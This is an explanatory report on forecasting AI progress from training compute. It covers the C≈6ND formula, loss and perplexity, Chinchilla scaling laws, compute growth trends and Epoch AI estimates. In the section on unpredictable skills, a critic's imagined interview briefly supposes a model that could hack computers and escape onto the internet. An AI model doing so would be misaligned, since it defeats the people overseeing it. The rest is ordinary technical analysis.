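# Forecasting AI from compute: why inputs are easier to predict than capabilities and the dates when they become useful

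## The quantities being forecast, from compute to usefulness

Forecasting AI from compute means estimating what future AI systems will be able to do based on the amount of calculation used to build them. These systems are mostly large language models, which are programs that learn from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next in it. Developers then train them further to answer questions, write software or carry out tasks. The approach caught on because models built with more calculation have tended to be better, and because calculation is easy to count.

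Forecasting AI's usefulness from compute takes several steps. Developers spend money on chips and run them for weeks or months to supply training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into a model. More compute lowers the model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text it has not seen. Models with a lower loss tend to get higher scores on tests, and at some score a model becomes worth using for a given job. A forecaster who wants to say when AI will take over a paralegal's document review has to account for each of these steps, and people understand some of them far better than others.

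Training compute is the total computation used to train a model, like the running total on an electricity meter. Loss measures how poorly the model predicts the next word, which is also what a phone keyboard does when it suggests one. A test score is the percentage of questions the model answers correctly. A translator might judge a model's usefulness by whether correcting its draft would take her less time than translating from scratch. Her answer depends on her fees, her client and the consequences of a mistake, none of which are properties of the model.

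### Training compute

The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For a language model, a short formula gives a good estimate of the total:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and working out how to adjust that parameter afterwards takes about four more operations.

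At the compute end of the chain, converting between a budget and a quantity of compute takes only multiplication and division. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) uses Pythia, a family of openly available models, in its experiments. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 6 × (12 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹), or 2.2 × 10²² FLOP. Suppose, in round figures, that a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. The training run then needs about 15,000 chip-hours and costs about $30,000.

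The formula also shows why a model's size is a poor guide to its training compute. Meta's Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters, fewer than the largest Pythia, but it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about 33 times as much as for that Pythia model. For most models, C ≈ 6ND leaves out only a little of the compute used in pretraining, the first stage of training. The main omission is the compute used to relate each token to earlier ones in a passage, which matters only when passages are very long for the model's size. The formula also leaves out everything after pretraining, and that omission has become large.

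### Loss

Pretraining repeatedly has a model predict the next token, compares the prediction with the text, and adjusts the model's parameters. The loss measures how poorly the model predicts. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The loss for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the loss for the sentence is the average of these values over its words.

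Say the model gave 5% to "really", 40% to "like" and 10% to "chocolate". The negative logarithms are 3.0, 0.9 and 2.3, and the loss is their average, about 2.1. A model that was certain of every word, and right, would get 0. A word to which the model gave one chance in a hundred adds 4.6 to the sum, so confident mistakes are expensive. For a text of n tokens:

L = −(1/n) Σ ln p(next token | the tokens before it)

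Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here about 8, which means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words. Researchers also call the loss "cross-entropy" or, because it is the logarithm of the perplexity, "log-perplexity".

Models with very different abilities can have similar losses. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Undoing the logarithm gives the typical probability that each model assigned to the token that came next: 37%, 40% and 47%. On this measure, the chatbot of 2022 and a system that solves open problems in mathematics are only ten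 percentage points apart.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for successful outputs. Compute used in that stage can therefore affect capability without changing the loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

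A low loss also doesn't prove that a model is competent at anything besides predicting the next token. In both experiments in *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction*, people consistently predicted worse than relatively small language models, even though those models could not have done the people's jobs.

### Straight lines and S-curves

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to existing models, that gives the loss (or some other measure) as a function of compute, data or model size. It is usually some version of a power law, y = a·x⁻ᵇ. Under a power law, multiplying x by a given factor always multiplies y by the same factor, wherever one starts. If b is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%, and the next ten times cuts it by 11% again. On ordinary graph paper the curve drops and then flattens. On logarithmic axes, where each step along means ten times more,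 it is a straight line with slope −b, because log y = log a − b·log x. (Text is partly unpredictable, so the real curve must eventually bend towards a floor, and the fitted formulas include a term for it.)

A test score cannot follow a power law for long because it cannot exceed 100%. It more often follows an S-curve, which is flat near the bottom, steep in the middle, and flat again near the top. The table shows invented examples of both shapes. In the score column, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by ten.

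| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss (power law) | Test score (S-curve) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 3.00 | 0.1% |
| 10²² | 2.67 | 1% |
| 10²³ | 2.38 | 9% |
| 10²⁴ | 2.12 | 50% |
| 10²⁵ | 1.89 | 91% |
| 10²⁶ | 1.69 | 99% |

Someone with only the first three rows could work out the rest of the loss column with simple arithmetic. The first three scores are much less help, because a curve that levels off at 30% fits them almost as well as one that rises to 100%. On a test of 100 questions, the scores in the first two rows would also be indistinguishable from zero. A forecaster can still convert the scores to odds and extrapolate a straight line if the ceiling is known to be 100% and the test is long enough to tell 0.1% from 1%. Both conditions often fail before the skill has shown up, which is when a forecast would be most valuable.

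### Three kinds of forecast

One kind of forecast gives the level of a quantity at a given date. For example, Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single capability score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a forecaster could predict the best model's score in December 2027. OpenAI's o3 scored about 147 in April 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored about 159 in March 2026. Anyone can check such a forecast against the actual score and measure the error in points.

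A forecaster can also use the same line to predict when a model will pass a given number, such as 175. The error is then measured in months or years, and a modest error about the slope can make it large. OpenAI's losses illustrate this. They fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR. A drop of 0.15, from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76, takes nearly seven years at the earlier pace and just under one at the later. A forecaster who had extended the line from GPT-4 in 2025 would have expected OpenAI to reach 0.76 around 2030, but it did so in 2026.

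Most people who ask about AI timelines want to know when AI will cross a particular threshold of usefulness, which is harder to predict than either of these. For example, predicting when a model will be good enough to keep a small firm's books unattended requires both the trend in scores and the score at which a model can do the job, and nobody knows that score until someone has tried. Suppose the best guess is that it lies between 165 and 185 on Epoch's index. At the pace from o3 to GPT-5.4 Pro, a little over a point a month, that range alone makes the date uncertain by about a year and a half, even if the trend holds perfectly.

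Language models earned essentially nothing for years, then began to bring in revenue soon after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, although loss had been falling all along. An analyst could have projected GPT-3's loss in advance without being able to tell that customers would start to pay at that level. Users tend to notice such a threshold only after a model has crossed it. The programmer Willison (2026) described the OpenAI and Anthropic models of late 2025 as an incremental improvement of the sort that "tips across an invisible capability line", after which many harder coding problems suddenly became feasible.

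One approach is to bound the threshold instead of estimating it. The "Direct Approach", which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published in 2023, imagines a judge who reads a text and tries to tell whether a person or a machine wrote it. Liu explains in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* that, under reasonable assumptions, halving the part of the loss that scale can remove would double the time the judge needs. The scaling law can then be extended to find the amount of compute at which the machine's work becomes indistinguishable from a person's over the length of a whole task. Assumptions about investment, chip prices and better algorithms convert that amount into a date. The date is an upper bound, because a machine might do the job well long before it could pass for the person who used to do it, and the method doesn't estimate how long before.

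### Predictable loss, unpredictable skills

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), from a group at the AI company Anthropic, is the standard statement of the contrast between the two ends of the chain. Its argument has lasted, although the models it covers are now historical. It describes a "paradoxical combination" in which loss improves with compute, data and model size along remarkably straight lines over several orders of magnitude, but nobody can predict the specific things a model will be able to do.

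Their explanation was that any one task is a tiny part of what a model predicts, so performance on it can change abruptly while overall performance changes smoothly, much as daily weather is harder to predict than seasonal averages. Their clearest example was three-digit addition, which GPT-3 family models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. (Researchers call such jumps emergent abilities and disagree about how many are real.) The weather analogy also implies that averages over many tasks should be easier to predict than single tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues cite some support for this in work that found clearer trends in results pooled across dozens of benchmarks.

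A language model accepts any input, so whole areas of ability can go unnoticed until somebody thinks to test them. Forecasts of test scores miss these areas even when abilities improve without sudden jumps, because they cover only tests that someone has written. For example, Ganguli and colleagues gave their models descriptions of criminal defendants from a Florida county and asked whether each would reoffend, a use they expressly did not recommend. Accuracy rose with model size. The largest model, which nobody had built for this task, reached 63%, against 66% for COMPAS, a commercial tool for the purpose.

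The paper also suggested that developers continue regardless because being able to predict a model's loss makes a large investment much less risky. A company knows roughly what improvement it is buying, even if it cannot list the products that will result.

A critic of loss forecasting, writing in the years just after GPT-3, made the same complaint more bluntly in an imagined interview with a forecaster. The forecaster has a very straight trend line for loss and can say how much chip time the next small drop will take. He can't say how much economic value that drop will bring, at what loss a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet, when models will solve a well-known set of language puzzles, or which skill will come after programming. The usual reply was to compare the line with Moore's law, the long-running trend of more and more transistors on a chip. Nobody could use that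 trend to predict which devices people would invent, but they could correctly infer from it that more surprises of the same sort were coming, which was worth knowing.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor were more sceptical in 2024 on their blog, AI Snake Oil. They argued that scaling laws describe only perplexity, while users care about new abilities, and that no comparable regularity guarantees new abilities will keep arriving. They were right about what the laws measure. They also thought developers might have only a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left, or none, but OpenAI's losses have since fallen faster than before.

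Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, made almost the same argument when OpenAI released those figures. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the loss axis. This is a little unfair, since OpenAI had kept that axis private and outsiders could hardly have made predictions on it. But even Pachocki, who could see it, doesn't name the "further transformative capabilities" he expects at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7.

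## How training compute is forecast

Forecasting training compute is mostly bookkeeping. A developer runs a number of chips for some length of time. Each chip has a top speed, and in practice it reaches only part of that speed because it spends time waiting for data and for other chips. So:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × length of run × share of peak speed achieved

Forecasters usually count chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, which can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. A hundred thousand H100s working at 40% of that speed for 90 days perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations. Forecasters can get the same total more simply by multiplying the money spent on the run by the compute that a dollar buys. The spending already reflects the number of chips and the length of the run, so multiplying by those as well would count them twice.

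Because the factors multiply, their growth rates multiply too. Epoch AI estimated the growth of each factor since 2018 for models that ranked among the ten largest when they came out. Each year, chips became 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and runs lasted 1.53 times as long, which together multiply compute by about 3.6. About three quarters of that growth came from using more chips for longer, which costs money, and a quarter from better chips. Training compute itself grew by a factor of about 4.2 a year, which differs from 3.6 because each factor is known for a different set of models. The share of peak speed achieved rose by a factor of perhaps 1.1 a year, though only 22 models had an estimate.

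### A forecast for December 2028

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, lists the yearly growth rates for the shorter route. Squaring each rate gives the growth over two years.

| Quantity | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest runs | 3.5× | 12× |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 2.2× |
| Product of the two | 5.2× | 27× |
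| Training compute, measured directly | 5× | 25× |

The last two rows agree closely, but this is partly luck, because the price figures start in 2023 and the compute figures start in 2020.

To turn a growth rate into an amount of compute, a forecaster needs a starting point. In July 2026, the largest training run with a public estimate was still that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and its *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost at around $500 million. Growth of five times a year from Grok 4's release gives about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in December 2026 and 1.2 × 10²⁹ in December 2028. The 90% interval for the growth rate is four to six times a year, which gives a range of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP for December 2028. The December 2028 run would cost about $36 billion.

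Construction plans offer a check on this. A run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would occupy the equivalent of 6.4 million H100s for nine months, again at 40% of peak speed. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of about 1.5 million, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million by January 2028. If Meta used all of Hyperion for a single run from March to December 2028, it would get about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, near the bottom of the range. For the trend to hold until then, a developer would have to link several sites or finish a much larger one. Forecasters should probably lower the estimate slightly to account for this.

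### What forecasters can count in advance

A data centre that draws a gigawatt, roughly the consumption of a million American homes, takes about two years to build, so a company that wants to train a model in a new one in late 2028 must be starting about now. Forecasters can check their estimates of its training compute against its land purchases, power contracts and chip orders. They have no similar way to check a forecast of what the 2028 model will be able to do.

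Companies also disclose some of their plans. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) draws on several statements from OpenAI, which had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 and expected to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatt range in 2027. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

The world's total compute is easier to predict than any one company's, because when one buyer changes its plans, another usually takes the chips. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, to its competitor Anthropic. The deal would have made a forecast of either company's compute wrong without affecting a forecast of the total. There are also many other buyers, since the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the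 world's supply at the end of 2025.

But even the total can jump. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and has grown by about 2.5 times a year since, according to Epoch AI. An analyst who extended the trend in 2022 would have missed the surge. Averaging also smooths the size of the largest single training run much less, because one company decides it.

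Compute is also easier to forecast because small setbacks change it only slightly. If the chips arrive two months late or run 10% slower than promised, the training run is a little later or uses about 10% less compute. A model's usefulness can depend on passing a threshold, so one that can almost keep a firm's books unattended may be worth nothing to the firm.

### Limits on growth

The length of the training run is the factor closest to its limit. A developer who waits can start with better chips and algorithms, so beyond some length, a run started today would do worse than a shorter one started later. Epoch AI puts this limit at about nine months, with a 90% interval of 6 to 14. Runs have grown longer by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020 and on that trend will reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs stop getting longer and nothing else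 changes, compute will grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year instead of 5, or 13 over two years instead of 25. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

If trends up to 2025 continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would draw about 9 gigawatts of power and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Epoch AI. The largest sites today are approaching one gigawatt. Spreading a training run across several sites would reduce the power needed at each one.

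The supply of chips has not held back the leading developers so far, because they could take a larger share of it. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their combined compute quadruples each year while the world's stock triples, their share will grow from 20% to 40% in two and a half years and to about 80% in five. They can't outgrow the industry much longer after that. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in November 2026 that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, so neither had slowed much yet.

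Money is probably the tightest limit. Investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Once the leading developers have used up the slack, quadrupling their compute every year would require that investment to more than double annually, even with better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch's author thinks this is feasible only if AI has by then begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. In June 2026, the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow within months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

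Data requirements grow more slowly than compute. If a developer increases a model's parameters and training tokens in proportion, C ≈ 6ND implies that the number of tokens grows with the square root of compute, so 25 times the compute requires five times as many tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, the run forecast for December 2028 would need about 630 trillion tokens, 42 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3 8B. A developer with 200 trillion distinct tokens would have to train on them about three times, or spend more of the compute on reinforcement learning, for which good training tasks are also scarce.

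### "AI and Compute" and what followed

The best-known extrapolation of training compute was badly wrong. OpenAI's "AI and Compute", a post from May 2018, reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing program. That compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew about tenfold a year. OpenAI wrote that past trends could not show how long the growth would last, but that it would be a mistake to be confident of an early end.

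AlphaGo Zero took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in October 2017, so growth of ten times a year would have taken the record to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by October 2019. The record had hardly risen by then, and even GPT-3, in May 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. The record did not reach 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP until GPT-4 in March 2023. A two-year forecast based on the tenfold trend would have been about 100 times too high, or nearly three and a half years early.

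Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, counted less than one doubling of training compute in the three years after 2018, compared with about ten in the three years before. Staying on the “AI and Compute” trend would have required a training run about 100 times the size of GPT-3's, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

Within two months of OpenAI's post, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that the growth was too expensive to continue for long. Compute per dollar was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. Companies were making up the difference by spending more, and even Google or Amazon could not have kept that up for more than about two and a half years. Much of the earlier growth may also have been a one-off, because researchers who had been training on a handful of chips found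 that they could use hundreds. They could not repeat that increase without building large dedicated clusters.

The original analysis also rested on just 15 systems, and the largest, AlphaGo Zero, was unusual because it used most of its compute to play simulated games against itself. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues gathered 123 systems from 1952 onwards for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). They fitted separate lines to ordinary models and to a group of very large ones that began with AlphaGo in late 2015. Compute doubled every 5.7 months for the ordinary models and every 9.9 months for the very large ones. OpenAI had fitted a single line through both groups, so the jump from ordinary to very large models looked like extremely fast growth. Lyzhov looked at the years after the jump and saw a stall in growth.

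This was a good account of the past, but the slower line did badly as a forecast. It had reached about 8 × 10²³ FLOP by early 2022 and, extended to March 2023, gives about 2 × 10²⁴. GPT-4, admittedly the largest model of its day and not a typical one, used ten times that. (Sevilla and colleagues had warned that the line rested on only 16 models and that the apparent slowdown might be noise.)

Others in 2022 also expected a slowdown. *AI and Compute*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calculated that the 3.4-month trend would become unaffordable before the end of the decade and suggested that growth might already be slowing. Hadshar describes a forecasting tournament that year in which the median forecasts for the cost of the largest training run of 2024 were only $35 million among people with strong forecasting records and $60 million among experts.

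In May 2024, Epoch AI repeated the exercise with three times as many models and estimated that training compute was growing 4 to 5 times a year. Starting from GPT-3, that rate gives 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest model of March 2023, and Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵. This is a weak test, because GPT-4 was among the models used to estimate the rate. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch got rates from 3 to 7 times a year, depending on which models it included. A forecaster in 2020 could therefore have predicted, nearly three years ahead, that GPT-4 would take between 6 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Both ends of that range are within a factor of about 3.5 of Epoch's estimate.

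A fairer test has since supported the 2024 rate of 4 to 5 times a year. Google's Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023, took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Growth at that rate gives 4.5 to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, when Grok 4 was released. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Grok 4 was on the trend for the largest runs, but by then the largest models were often not the best ones. At fivefold growth a year, training compute would have grown 56-fold in the two and a half years after GPT-4, but most of the leading models from that period, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more and did not clearly beat them.

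OpenAI had multiplied training compute by about 100 with each whole-numbered GPT. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. But Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 very likely took less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. If Grok 4 was the largest training run of its time, the pattern's figure for GPT-5 was too high by at least a factor of two.

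The explanation is post-training, the further training that follows pretraining. Developers used to put about 100 times as much compute into pretraining as into post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways of using reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length before answering, which made extra post-training much better value for money. As a rough illustration, Epoch imagines a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, a model with the same amount of post-training but only $20 million of pretraining could perform equally well.

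OpenAI could have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments and training tasks than it had time for while Anthropic was beating it at coding. The final training run for OpenAI's flagship model shrank even though the company's total compute was still growing quickly. Its spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

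Epoch expected the dip to be short. By one estimate, developers were increasing reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, a reinforcement learning stage that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, and after that a developer could only keep scaling reinforcement learning by making the whole training run larger. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

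OpenAI has since released GPT-6 but does not publish its training compute, so outsiders can't check directly how large the run was. The trend implied a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026, five times the compute used for Grok 4, but no run of that size had a public estimate. Even so, runs larger than Grok 4's have very likely taken place. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and developers would have little reason to build such sites if they meant to keep training at the scale of 2025. The dashboard's growth rate of five times a year describes the period up to early 2025 better than the period since, because Epoch has had little recent data on closed models.

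### How large the error is now

In 2018, OpenAI could confirm most of its training compute estimates with the people who had trained the models, and it aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. Estimates for today's closed models are often worse. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold range. For Claude 3 Opus, it inferred the compute from benchmark scores. That is a reasonable way to fill a gap in the data, but nobody can use the resulting figure to test whether compute predicts benchmark scores.

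Estimates for whole companies are better. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes two independent ways to estimate OpenAI's computing capacity, by converting its disclosed electrical capacity into chips and by dividing its reported cloud bill by rental prices. These give the equivalent of 1.74 million and 1.64 million H100s for the end of 2025, but differ more for the end of 2024, at 384,000 and 506,000. Anthropic's computing capacity is harder to estimate. It has about three quarters of OpenAI's electrical capacity, according to an OpenAI memo, but its reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's.

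A company's total compute doesn't determine the size of its next training run. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about equally between research and development and inference (running finished models for users), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI found from press reports that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute had gone to experiments. If a company raises the final run's share of its compute from 10% to 20%, the run doubles in size without any new chips. It is also unclear what to count as training compute. When a large model generates training text for a smaller one, the large model's compute arguably counts toward both.

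Political decisions can also cause errors in forecasts based on chip orders and building sites. A government can ban the export of advanced chips, and residents can block a data centre after the developer has bought the land. These decisions can severely affect one country's developers, but they probably affect the world's total compute less, because most of the chips will end up somewhere else.

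Growth of 4 to 6 times a year becomes 16 to 36 times over two years, so uncertainty about the growth rate gives a two-year forecast of the largest run's compute an error of a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. When compute grows fivefold a year, that equals three months of growth. Uncertainty about the starting point is larger if the compute of the largest run of December 2026 is as uncertain as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was, because that error is a factor of three, or eight months. If the two errors are independent, they combine to a factor of a little over three, or almost nine months.

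A break in the trend like the one after 2018 would cause far larger errors, and a forecast for one named model can be wrong because a single company changes its plans. If compute grows more slowly, the same error in compute will also become a larger error in months. At 2.5 times a year, the current growth rate of chip sales, an error of a factor of three in compute is equivalent to 14 months.

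## The scaling law for loss: how it is fitted and used

To predict a model's loss from its training compute, a developer trains many small models, fits a formula to their losses and extends it to the size of the planned model. Loss changes so regularly with scale that developers can use models costing a few thousand dollars each to forecast the loss of one that costs hundreds of millions.

### Fitting the formula

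The best-known formula comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Google's AI company DeepMind. The researchers trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Some models were large for the amount of text and others small, so that the researchers could separate the effect of size from the effect of data.

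Each run has to go to its planned end. Developers gradually reduce the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters, and much of the improvement comes as it gets small. A long run has a higher loss at its halfway point than a run planned to be half as long, so the fit uses only final losses. The formula is:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the final loss, and N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have. A/N^α is the penalty for the model's limited size, and B/D^β the penalty for its limited training data. A and B set how large the penalties are, while α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. If α is 0.34, a model with ten times the parameters has a size penalty 2.2 times smaller.

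A program then searches for the five constants that bring the predicted losses closest to the recorded ones. It compares logarithms, so a 1% miss counts the same whether the loss is high or low. The penalty grows with the square of a small miss but only in proportion to the size of a large one, which keeps a few odd runs from distorting the curve. The search starts from a guess and improves it step by step until no small change helps. It can get stuck on a mediocre answer, so researchers repeat it from many starting points. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) used 4,500 starting points when they repeated Hoffmann's fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*.

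### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. If a developer trains on 20 tokens per parameter, C = 6ND becomes C = 120N², so 10²¹ FLOP is enough to train a model with √(10²¹/120) ≈ 2.9 billion parameters on 58 billion tokens. The size penalty is 406.4/(2.9 × 10⁹)^0.34, which is 0.25, and the data penalty is 410.7/(5.8 × 10¹⁰)^0.28, which is 0.40. Adding E gives a loss of 2.34.

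| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.9 billion | 58 billion | 0.25 | 0.40 | 2.34 |
| 10²³ | 29 billion | 580 billion | 0.11 | 0.21 | 2.01 |
| 10²⁵ | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion | 0.05 | 0.11 | 1.85 |

The part of the loss above E halves with each hundredfold increase in compute, from 0.65 to 0.32 to 0.16. The smallest of these models has a perplexity of about 10, which means its uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely tokens. The largest has a perplexity of 6.4, and no amount of compute would bring perplexity below 5.4.

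If a developer splits each compute budget optimally between model size and data, the two penalties combine into one and the formula becomes L(C) = E + k/C^γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β), or about 0.15.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues used an earlier formula without a floor. They fitted the loss as a pure power law of compute with an exponent of 0.05. According to a survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), nearly everyone who leaves out the floor gets about the same exponent. Leaving it out makes little difference over a short range of compute but a large difference over a long one. Starting from a loss of 2.34 at 10²¹ FLOP, a pure power law with that exponent gives 1.47 at 10²⁵ FLOP, while the formula with a floor gives 1.85.

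### Dividing compute between size and data

With a fixed budget, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. Replacing D with C/(6N) leaves a formula in which only N can vary, and plotting the loss against N gives a valley. At the bottom, a slight change in either direction raises one penalty exactly as much as it lowers the other:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The best N therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both grow as the square root of compute, and the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that, with both exponents near 0.35, a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter requires B to be about 2.85 times A. It also finds that the 20-to-1 guidance holds up well when the inputs to the fit are perturbed.

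Kaplan and colleagues had earlier concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the model becomes more than 150 times as large under Kaplan's rule and 32 times as large under Hoffmann's.

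Developers followed the first rule for two years. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their own rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute budget as Gopher. That budget was nearly 200 times the largest at which they had compared models of different sizes. Chinchilla predicted every part of a standard collection of texts better than Gopher did. Some of that advantage may have come from seeing more of the test text in training, since it was trained on four times as much text. But Chinchilla also did better on most tests of knowledge and reasoning, and it needed about a quarter as much compute to run.

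The disagreement came from how the two groups ran their experiments. Kaplan's group used the same learning-rate schedule for every model, and Hoffmann's group argued that this made shorter training look worse than it was. They also pointed out that many of the earlier models had fewer than 100 million parameters. Researchers who later reproduced the 2020 result found that the schedule mattered little. The main causes were how Kaplan's group counted compute in the model's last layer, a warm-up period that was too long for small models, and training settings that the group had not adjusted for model size. With those corrected, the 2020 method gives nearly the same answer as the 2022 one.

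### What the replication corrected

Hoffmann's own results contained a smaller disagreement. The group had also estimated the best split directly, by comparing models of different sizes trained with the same compute. For Gopher's budget, this method gave about 67 billion parameters, while the fitted formula gave 40 billion. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI calculated that the formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann's group had trained Chinchilla on 20.

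Epoch's researchers did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart. Each dot's position gave the model's size and compute, and the dot's colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. When they refitted the formula, they got clearly different constants: E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

The original paper had two faults. First, the fitting program averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them up, and this scaling made the search stop before it had found the best constants. One of Hoffmann's lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explained a suspiciously narrow confidence interval for one exponent, from 0.454 to 0.455. Justifying an interval that narrow would have taken about 600,000 training runs. Second, the paper rounded the fitted value of β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about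 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

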